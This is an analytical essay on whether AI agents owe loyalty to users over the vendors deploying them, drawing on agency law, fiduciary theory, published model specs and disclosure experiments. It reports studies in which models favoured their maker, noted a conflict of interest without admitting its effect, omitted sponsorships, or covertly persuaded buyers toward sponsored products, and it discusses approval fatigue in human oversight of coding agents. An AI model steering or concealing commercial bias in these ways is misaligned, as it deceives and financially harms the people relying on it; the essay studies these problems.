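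But a human agent's loyalty has limits too. Agency law requires her to obey only lawful instructions, and nobody calls a lawyer disloyal for refusing to forge a document. A rule that stops an AI agent from helping with fraud isn't disloyal either, because it protects other people from the principal. A rule that makes the agent prefer a sponsor is disloyal in the agency-law sense, because it takes money from the principal and gives it to the vendor, but a vendor can leave that rule out. So although a program will always follow several sets of rules, the objection doesn't show that a vendor must use its own rules against the principal.

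Desai and Riedl see the same tension in OpenAI's ranking of instructions. A platform whose instructions outrank those of its users can refuse to help them defame someone, but it can also deny them the best deal. They conclude that under the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, an agent that steered shoppers away from a competitor's goods would legally be the agent of the company deploying it, not of the shopper.

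### A duty that comes from inviting reliance

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, derives the duty from how the vendor designs its product. Lange starts from three features of the relationship between vendor and user. The vendor has discretion over interests central to the user's welfare, the user can't protect herself against how the vendor uses that discretion, and her reliance grows as she shares information and adapts the assistant to her needs.

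These features are not enough, since an employer has similar power over its employees without being their fiduciary. The vendor must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, and she must reasonably rely on that. Lange argues that a vendor can give this undertaking without stating it in the contract. An assistant that remembers what she likes, shows concern for her and offers advice presents itself as acting for her and invites her to rely on the company behind it. Lange adds that fiduciary law typically recognises such undertakings even where the contract disavows them. If courts accepted this for AI, a vendor could not avoid fiduciary duties simply by calling itself a software supplier in its terms of service.

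The strength of the undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long the vendor means people to use it. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the vendor owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. If two companies share control, they share the duties. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would qualify in the ordinary course of use, so a Dot that reads its owner's email probably would too. A firm that signs up for an agent, uses it to find a hosting service and closes its account the next day might get no protection, although it loses the same $200 a month. Lange's list of interests also includes mental health, attention and the capacity to make decisions, and a firm's purchasing budget fits awkwardly among them.

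Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, puts more weight on human-like design, arguing that a company that builds a chatbot to behave like an adviser takes on some of an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson also answers the objection that a tool, such as a hammer, owes nobody loyalty. A hammer doesn't offer guidance on every part of a person's life, and in any case the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot. This reply is good for a chatty assistant but weaker for a purchasing agent that works silently inside a firm's accounting software. If the duty depends on human-like design, a vendor might even avoid it by making its agent less friendly.

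Lange's version of loyalty is also demanding, and is closer to trust law than to corporate law. A trustee who invests trust money in her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she had a personal interest in the decision. By the same reasoning, a vendor that trains its assistant to keep people engaged for the sake of revenue is disloyal even if no user is harmed. The vendor must remove the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. Lange offers the duties as standards for how companies should organise themselves, not as claims users can bring in court.

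### Power without an agreement

Courts impose duties on a controlling shareholder because he can direct property in which other people have a stake, even though he never agrees to serve the minority shareholders and may not invite their trust. None of the work on AI agents discussed here bases a vendor's duty on this doctrine, but by analogy it could cover the customers whom the other theories miss. The firm that used an agent for one day had no lasting relationship with the vendor, and the terms of service may have denied any agency relationship, but for a few minutes the vendor could decide how the firm's money would be spent.

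Lange's example of the employer is a reason not to base a duty on power alone. However, an employer uses its power to run its own business, whereas a controlling shareholder has power over decisions that a company makes for all its shareholders, and a vendor has power over purchases that an agent makes with somebody else's money. This similarity seems a good reason to treat vendors like controlling shareholders, but a judge who did so would be extending the law a long way, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed even the definition of a controlling shareholder.

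### Directors who already have someone to serve

The idea that technology companies should be fiduciaries predates AI agents. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin called for the law to treat online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those that doctors and lawyers owe. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and can't also serve users faithfully if the company makes its money by exploiting what it knows about them. They also questioned how anyone would enforce the duty at scale and feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures, as Lange notes.

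If the hosting vendor's agent steered 50,000 firms to the vendor's own service, the vendor would earn $180 million a year. A duty of loyalty to those firms would require the vendor's directors to give up much of that money.

Balkin replied that directors may seek profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly observe that in healthcare and finance, fiduciary duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Lange responds by narrowing the claim to assistants that people use over long periods, not digital platforms in general, and says the duty would supplement regulation and competition policy.

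The replies rebut the charge that the two duties contradict each other. A board can't break the law even when doing so would be profitable, and the business judgment rule would usually protect directors who gave up some revenue to keep their customers' trust. Khan and Pozen are more persuasive about how companies would behave. Directors under pressure from shareholders have a reason to read a duty to users as narrowly as they can. In a hospital, a doctor's own licence and professional obligations help protect patients when the owners' interests conflict with theirs. An AI agent has neither, and the vendor can retrain it.

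### A duty set by statute

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose the duty on developers and deployers. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a federal law on workplace benefits, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Under a similar rule, a vendor would owe loyalty while its agent was choosing a product for someone but not while it was setting the price of a subscription. The vendor would have at least four obligations:

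1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. Prevent the agent from steering users towards the vendor's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's clear consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

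The second obligation is looser than agency law. A vendor could sell its own hosting for $1,000 without breaking it, and the word "materially" would make small overcharges open to dispute. The third is strict. If an agent bought from a rival, the vendor could not use the purchase to learn the rival's prices, even if this did the buyer no harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this to a lawyer who trades shares on what a client has told him, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing.

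Their proposal covers only consumers, so it would not help the firm in the hosting case. It would begin with sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance, which may be easiest because companies there are used to fiduciary duties. But the brief's example of disloyalty, a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel, would probably fall outside the first stage.

Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026. Providers of AI agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which would keep a list of those meeting basic standards of privacy and security. The bill would also prohibit behaviour that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". If "custodial user agent" includes the vendor, the ban would cover a sale like the one in the hosting case when the buyer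 is a protected user, since the vendor gains $300 and the buyer loses $200. The ban would be narrower than a duty of loyalty, because a vendor could still profit secretly from a purchase as long as the user was no worse off.

The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of checking an agent's identity and the limits of its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the bill doesn't require vendors to adopt the resulting standard, and suggest making adoption a condition of registration. In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft, and they thought its future in the Senate was uncertain.

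### Loyalty as a design goal

Agency law can also guide how companies build agents, even where no court would enforce it. Desai and Riedl treat it as a specification, the list of requirements engineers write before building something. Many developers already train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The hosting agent could meet all three requirements by buying a service that works and reporting the price accurately, and the firm would still overpay by $200 a month. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure of whether the agent is acting on the user's behalf. Engineers can test software before release in ways they could never test a human employee, and Desai and Riedl suggest that the law could protect companies whose agents pass rigorous tests.

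Kolt is more cautious, because turning loyalty into instructions for a machine is, on some level, the unsolved alignment problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Agency law usually keeps human agents loyal by threatening their income or rewarding good results, but money doesn't motivate software. A developer could program an agent to seek money, but that would create the self-interest that agency law tries to restrain. This seriously limits what the law can do to an AI agent directly. It matters less for the conflict considered here, because the vendor does care about money and the law can hold it financially liable.

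Kolt suggests presuming that an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions promote the user's interests. Kolt adapts the idea from writing on privacy. It also resembles entire fairness review, though Kolt does not make that comparison. But the explanation would come from the system whose loyalty is in doubt. In Betley and colleagues' bubble test, Claude often noted its conflict of interest without acknowledging any effect on its answer.

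### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Some vendors publish principles that address loyalty in their own terms. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of its Model Spec organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation of its approach.

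OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps much the same order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. On a travel site that uses an OpenAI model, the site's instructions would therefore still limit what the traveller could ask for. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

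In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI committed to optimising for benefit to users rather than for revenue. It also committed not to compromise its models' objectivity through system prompts.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Under the constitution, Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that deploy it, then users, though the order is not strict. A business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude may consider whether its actions would cause Anthropic legal, financial or reputational harm. Apart from that, it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs, advises or helps people.

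Both companies promise to restrain their self-interest more than the law requires of an ordinary seller. Their promises protect users less from the interests of the businesses that deploy their models. In both systems, the business ranks above the user, and the business may be the one that earns the commission.

### What a published promise is worth

A vendor can change its principles at any time, and OpenAI has issued new editions of its Model Spec at least twice since February 2025. Users' rights depend mainly on the terms of service, because publishing principles is not the same as signing a contract with each user.

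A promise may still have legal effects, which gives a cautious vendor a reason to promise less. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promised objective advice while secretly selling recommendations would be an obvious target. The agency's 2024 cases against AI companies were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about what its AI lawyer could do. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC might also treat an agent's favouritism towards its vendor as an unfair practice, which would not require a broken promise, but they find the agency's approach to AI agents unclear. On Lange's theory, a public commitment to put users first would also help show that the vendor had undertaken to act for them.

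A written principle also does not guarantee that training has worked. Anthropic asks Claude not to favour the company, yet every Claude model leaned towards Anthropic in Betley and colleagues' job test.

Principles about a model's behaviour also have little effect on decisions that companies make outside the model. Anthropic's constitution may influence how Claude compares two products in Amazon's shopping assistant, but Amazon decides which products the assistant's search tool returns and in what order.

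## Disclosure and informed consent

A principal can permit what a duty of loyalty would otherwise forbid. In the hosting case, the firm could knowingly agree to buy the vendor's own service. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* compares this agency rule with a similar one in corporate law, which lets shareholders excuse a disloyal act by vote if they know everything relevant and are not coerced. The minority shareholders' vote at UOP failed this test because they were not sufficiently informed.

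Disclosure is a cheap safeguard that leaves the decision to the principal. But people use the word for three different things.

| What the vendor does | In the hosting case | What this is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes that a relationship exists | Its website lists the hosting service among its businesses | Customers, journalists and regulators know where to look for steering |
| Tells the principal about one transaction | The agent mentions that its vendor owns the $1,200 service | The firm can discount the recommendation or check it |
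| Obtains consent after giving all material facts | The firm sees all three offers and the vendor's stake, then agrees to pay $1,200 | The vendor may make a sale that would otherwise breach its duty |

Accounting standards such as IAS 24 require companies to publish their related-party relationships. Publishing a relationship can help even if few customers read about it, because the company may change its behaviour. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites research on health and safety warnings which found that any benefits came more from the disclosing companies changing their behaviour than from the people who received the warnings changing theirs.

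### Consent under section 8.06

Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a principal's consent excuses an agent's disloyal act only if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent acts in good faith in obtaining the consent.
2. The agent discloses all material facts that it knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment.
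3. The agent otherwise deals fairly with the principal.
4. The consent covers a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

The words "should know" make it harder for a vendor to claim it did not know. If its agent found the $1,000 service and rejected it, the vendor probably has a record of that on its own computers.

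An agent does not have to disclose facts that the principal has indicated she already knows or does not want to know. A vendor might try to use this exception by adding a waiver to its terms of service, but clicking through those terms does little to show that a customer does not want to hear about a cheaper offer.

The fourth condition helps with small, frequent purchases, where asking for consent each time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The firm could agree in advance to let the agent buy the vendor's services whenever they cost no more than the best alternative it finds. A general permission to "favour our partners" is harder to defend because it doesn't specify a type of transaction.

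These conditions bind a vendor only if the law treats it as the principal's agent, which is uncertain. They are still a useful standard for judging what vendors disclose.

### What the hosting firm would need to know

Suppose the agent recommends the vendor's hosting because its instructions tell it to prefer the vendor's services when options are otherwise equal. An adequate notice might read:

> We recommend our own hosting service at $1,200 a month. Two other services meet your requirements equally well, at $1,000 and $1,050. Ours would cost you $2,400 a year more than the cheapest. We keep about $300 a month if you choose ours and earn nothing if you choose another. Our agent compared only these three services, and we instruct it to prefer ours when services are equal. It has not bought anything yet, and you can choose any of the three.

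The offers that the agent passed over are the most important part of the disclosure. Without them, the firm would know that the vendor had a stake but not what that stake was costing the firm. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a consumer may never see the options her agent rejected or how it reasoned.

The case for disclosing the $300 is less obvious, since ordinary shops don't reveal their profit margins. But the firm believes this agent works for it, and the figure shows how far the vendor could lower its price. Signal's $24 study contained similar information.

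A "Sponsored" label would reveal only that someone had a commercial interest in the recommendation. It would also be misleading here, because nobody paid the vendor to recommend its own service. Erickson suggests that an agent could state the specific conflict at the top of its message whenever a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised, and decline to answer if the conflict is serious enough. This would be more informative than a label, but an agent could do it and still leave out the $1,000 offer.

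The firm would learn even less from a clause in the terms of service. The clause might state that the vendor "may have commercial relationships" with some services, and the firm would accept it long before asking for hosting. Companies used such clauses well before AI agents. Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest quotes one from the broker Charles Schwab, which stated that Schwab, its staff or its clients "may have" positions in the companies it wrote about.

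Cain and Don Moore tested this kind of vague warning on 112 students, who estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some then read that whoever supplied it "may have been trying" to influence their answer. Others were told which way that person wanted to influence them, or that the figure was random. The students' answers followed the suggested figures, and the type of warning made no significant difference. Clearer wording alone may therefore not be enough, at least when readers have no other information.

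### The FTC's endorsement rules

The FTC's endorsement guidelines require people who endorse a product to disclose connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of what they say. For example, an influencer must disclose that a company is paying them to praise its shampoo. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but they find it unclear whether or how regulators will enforce them.

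The guidelines are better suited to an agent that recommends a product than to one that buys it without asking, since the second may never send the buyer anything that looks like an endorsement. They also focus on the connection between vendor and product, so a hosting vendor might comply by stating that it owns the recommended service, without mentioning that two others are cheaper. The firm would then know about the conflict but still lack the facts that section 8.06 requires for consent.

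### Labels in an online bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether labels protect buyers from an AI system that promotes products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

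| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

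The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the models to persuade, and it was similar across all five. Only 22.3% of people reported any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them openly, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted.

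The warning and labels lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would leave the rate at about twice that of the search page. The comparison is also less certain because the group with labels took part in a second study, a few weeks after the group without them.

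The models' methods may help explain why labels did so little. Buyers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added warnings about the other books or described them flatly. The researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so this is only a correlation. If the tactics do influence choices, labeling the sponsored book misses much of the problem, because buyers can't learn from the label that the chatbot has undersold the other books.

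One result suggests that the steering did little harm. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. If the chatbot had talked people into books they did not want, more of them should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction. When they revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly changed with the search page.

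This is good evidence that steering people between similar products does not necessarily leave them with something they like less. It is weaker evidence about overcharging, because the books came from lists of readers' favourites, the researchers chose the sponsored ones at random, and participants did not pay for them. The hosting firm might be just as happy with the vendor's service and still lose $200 a month.

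People may not notice a disclosure. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put personalised advertisements into a chatbot's answers in an experiment with 179 people. Even with an advertising disclosure on the page, about half noticed no advertisements. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. An agent should therefore be able to answer such questions truthfully, but models in Wu and colleagues' flight test often failed to mention a sponsorship.

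### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can also make an adviser's advice more biased. In the experiment, described in detail in Cain's dissertation, 147 students either guessed the value of the coins in six jars or advised those who were guessing. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate, and others when their estimator guessed high.

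| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, but estimators increased their discount by less than $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have warned the other person, which the researchers call moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

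The experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice partly corrected their guesses and a hidden conflict barely reduced the estimators' earnings. Their earnings fell further after disclosure, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A follow-up with 261 people used house prices, which participants could judge better, and estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict. According to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Sunita Sah successfully repeated the house-price study in 2019, though she found little or no effect on how people used the advice.

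*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2011) repeated the estimators' side of the coin experiment online, using the average advice from the original. The average error, measured against unbiased advisers' estimates of the jars' value, was $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. But the people who saw the disclosure also received more inflated advice than those who faced a hidden conflict. The result shows that they did not correct for the inflation. It does not show that disclosure would have hurt them if the advice had stayed the same.

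Disclosure has reduced bias in other experiments, three of which Cain and Banker (2020) discuss in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when advisers could build a reputation and clients received feedback, Church and Kuang when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically obvious. In Church and Kuang's, for example, a client could ask the system to penalise an adviser, and it did so automatically if the advice had been bad. Real advisers can usually defend their advice, and many sincerely believe it.

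Cain is defending his own earlier work, but his objection is sound. A hosting vendor can always say that its service seemed more reliable. But an AI vendor has less room for excuses than a doctor, because investigators can give its agent the same task a thousand times.

It is uncertain whether disclosure would make AI agents more biased too. A program presumably feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment the models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them. The main difference was that, with labels, they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The vendor's employees might still respond as human advisers do. Once the terms of service mention commercial relationships, a manager may feel more comfortable instructing the agent to favour a partner.

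Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers earned a prize only if the other person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended that die, 52% of people complied if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but it also made refusing feel like accusing the adviser. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that the pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source. People probably find it easier to refuse a program than a person, though perhaps less so if the vendor has designed it to seem like a friend.

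Disclosure may also hurt honest advisers. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict, and they call the resulting damage to trust a disclosure penalty. Even a vendor whose agent never steers users toward the vendor's interests may therefore prefer to disclose as little as the law allows.

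### Schwab's cash

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, invests clients' money automatically. It charged no advisory fee. Instead, Schwab kept part of each client's portfolio in cash at an affiliated bank, which lent the money out and earned more interest than it paid the client.

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three Schwab subsidiaries over what they had told clients about this cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's required disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined" method of building portfolios. The subsidiaries did not disclose that their own analyses showed these allocations would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions. They agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without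 admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

A client would have struggled to spot the cost because it never appeared as a fee. Suppose she held $10,000 of her $100,000 account in cash. If the bank paid her 0.5% on the cash and lent it at 3%, it would earn $250 a year. If she could have earned 5% by investing the cash, she would miss out on $450 a year.

In a statement published in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, Schwab said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash, and that "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue". This does not answer the SEC's charge, even if it is true, because a client could know that Schwab profited from her cash without knowing that Schwab's own analyses projected the arrangement would leave her worse off. In the terms of section 8.06, she would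 know about the relationship but lack a material fact.

An AI vendor could have similar information from testing how often its agent chooses the vendor's own services and how much more customers pay as a result. If the vendor disclosed that it owns those services but left out the test results, it would repeat Schwab's omission.

American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and the SEC can demand their internal records. Even so, the settlement came more than three years after the period it covered. No regulator plays a comparable role for customers of a shopping agent, although the FTC can act against deception.

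### Letting an agent read the small print

Much of the evidence against disclosure concerns people, who overlook notices or don't know how far to discount advice. A program can read forty pages of terms in seconds. The hosting firm could give the vendor's notice to a second agent from an unrelated company. If that agent found an equivalent service for $1,000, it could flag the price difference without having to estimate the first agent's bias.

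Allouah and colleagues found in a mock shop that models respond to labels, but an agent that always avoided sponsored products would sometimes reject the best one.

Asking the vendor's agent to read the disclosure would not solve the problem. Claude's answers in the AI bubble test suggest that a model can recognise a conflict without correcting for it. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that an agent may agree to a website's terms without pausing for the user's approval. If the vendor's agent accepts terms that disclose the vendor's conflict, the principal may not learn of the conflict. Section 8.06 requires the principal's consent, and a vendor should not be able to give that consent on her behalf through a program the vendor controls.

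A second agent also won't learn about offers the vendor leaves out of the notice, such as the $1,000 service, unless it finds them by searching for them itself. Still, a program could read a long notice in full, which weakens one common argument against full disclosure, that nobody will read it. A vendor could give the principal a few sentences and supply the complete list of offers in a form that other programs can check. Giving the second agent power to block the purchase would go beyond disclosure.

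### When disclosure works

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if a consumer has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and has alternatives if she dislikes the terms. The experiments broadly support this.

The principal's own skill matters because a principal who distrusts the agent needs something better to rely on. In Robertson's coin experiment, people with no adviser were wrong by $11.65 on average, so ignoring a biased adviser would not have helped much. Robertson therefore expects disclosure to work better where the adviser knows little more than the client. A firm with an experienced technical manager could act on the hosting notice more easily than a firm that uses the agent because nobody there understands hosting, although the second firm could still see the prices.

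A principal needs less skill to judge offers that are easy to compare. Anyone can see that $1,000 is less than $1,200 for the same service, but two holidays may differ in a dozen ways, and the agent's description can make either look better. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had unconflicted advice. But this seemed to happen only if they received both at once, knew which was which, and could clearly see that the conflicted advice was biased.

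The principal also needs to be able to refuse. Lynch's committee understood Alcatel's conflict of interest but gave in to its ultimatum. An agent's principal should learn about the conflict before the purchase and be able to choose another seller without losing the agent's help. In the dice experiments, people followed bad advice less often when they could decide in private or had time to think. American lawyers who want to do business with a client must advise the client in writing to consider consulting an independent lawyer and allow a reasonable opportunity to do so. A hosting vendor could similarly hold its offer open while the firm gets another quote.

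Competition might protect some principals without a disclosure rule. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure can increase bias and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. However, competition can protect clients this way only if they can tell good advice from bad.

The full notice is most likely to help a firm whose manager can compare the three services and reject the vendor's. The manager would have little reason to pay $1,200, and a vendor that expected this might offer its hosting for $1,000. The notice would not help a traveller whose agent had already booked a non-refundable room.

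## Approval by someone independent of the vendor

Disclosure leaves the principal to protect herself, while independent approval makes someone else responsible for checking the deal, or at least ensures that someone checks it.

When a controlling shareholder sells to the company it controls, it has influence on both sides, so the buyer may have nobody willing to refuse. A special committee of independent directors gives the buyer its own negotiator. The conditions in *M&F Worldwide*, such as independent members and the power to refuse the deal definitively, are meant to ensure that the committee can bargain independently of the controlling shareholder.

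### How a committee came to accept $3.1 billion

Grupo México, a holding company, owned 54.17% of Southern Peru Copper Corporation and had 63.08% of the votes. It also owned 99.15% of Minera México, a private mining company that was short of cash. In February 2004, Grupo México proposed that Southern Peru buy Minera with new shares worth $3.05 billion. *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2011), the Court of Chancery's post-trial opinion, describes how Southern Peru's committee dealt with the offer.

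The board asked four directors to "evaluate" the proposal but gave them no express power to negotiate or to look for other deals. The directors hired a leading law firm, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a mining consultant. By June, Grupo México wanted $3.147 billion. Goldman valued Minera at $1.7 billion under its middle assumptions. Only its most generous assumptions, applied to Minera's own unadjusted forecasts, produced a value close to the asking price.

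Less than two weeks later, Goldman used the same method to value Southern Peru itself at $2.06 billion, although its stock market value was $3.19 billion. One director testified that this "somewhat comforted" the committee. If Southern Peru's shares were overpriced, paying with them seemed to cost less. But the company was still giving up $3.1 billion, because the shares could be sold for cash at their market price, as the defendants accepted at trial.

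In July the committee offered 52 million shares, worth about $2.1 billion. In October it agreed to 67.2 million, worth $3.1 billion. It had also suggested fixing the number of shares instead of their value. When the deal closed in April 2005, the 67.2 million shares were worth $3.75 billion. The committee did not withdraw its support before the shareholders voted, though it could have.

The directors had treated the controller's deal as the only one available and then looked for ways to justify it. A buyer who thought its own shares were overpriced might instead have asked Grupo México to buy them at a premium. Strine called the directors' state a "controlled mindset", a phrase quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011), and he did not need to find that they were corrupt. The court awarded $1.26 billion in damages. According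 to National Law Review's *When a Special Committee Is Not So Special*, the defendants owed more than $2 billion when the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in August 2012.

A manager who receives a single recommendation from an AI agent can fall into the same habit. If she asks whether $1,200 a month is reasonable for hosting, the agent can probably find a comparison that makes the price look reasonable. She learns more by asking what else the firm could buy.

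### Six tests for a reviewer

None of the work on AI agents discussed here turns the conditions for a special committee into tests for an agent's purchases. By analogy, a reviewer would have to pass these:

1. The principal requires the review before the agent starts choosing. A review that follows a non-refundable booking can only lead to a complaint.
2. The reviewer is independent. It gains nothing from the choice, and the vendor can't replace it, retrain it or cut off its income.
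3. It is informed, which means that it sees the offers the agent rejected and knows what the vendor earns from each.
4. It has a source of advice other than the vendor's agent.
5. It is free of pressure, whether from a deadline, a threat like Alcatel's or a long queue of other requests.
6. It can say no, and the principal can then buy elsewhere or go without.

Southern Peru's committee had separate advisers and good information, but its members did not behave as if they could refuse.

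The table applies the tests to five possible reviewers.

| Test | The principal | Purchasing officer | Second agent | Outside auditor | Users' body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | If the agent must ask | Above a set value | Yes, if the firm requires it | No, it checks the agent from time to time | For general rules only |
| Independent | Yes | Usually | If its maker has no stake in the market | If it doesn't depend on the vendor for income | If the vendor doesn't fund it |
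| Informed | Rarely | In part | As far as its own search reaches | Potentially the best of the five | Only if the vendor or an auditor tells it |
| Separately advised | Rarely | If she gets her own quotes | If it searches for itself | Yes | If it can pay experts |
| Free of pressure | Not after many requests | Depends on her workload | It does not tire | Less so if it wants another contract | Mostly |
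| Able to say no | Yes | Yes | If the firm gives it a veto | Not to one purchase | To a rule, not to one purchase |

### The principal, one click at a time

A principal who approves each purchase is independent of the vendor and can refuse. The weakness of this check is that she may stop looking closely at what she approves because the requests keep coming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue."

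The best figures on human approval come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. Each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more others.

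Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so buyers spending their own money may be more careful. But an overpriced hosting contract looks like any other contract, which makes it harder to spot than a command that deletes files, which looks dangerous to a programmer who reads it.

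People also tend to stop reviewing every step as they get used to an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of how much autonomy users allow Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this to mean that they have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's assistant, since broken code tends to get noticed, but a firm whose hosting works gets no signal to step in.

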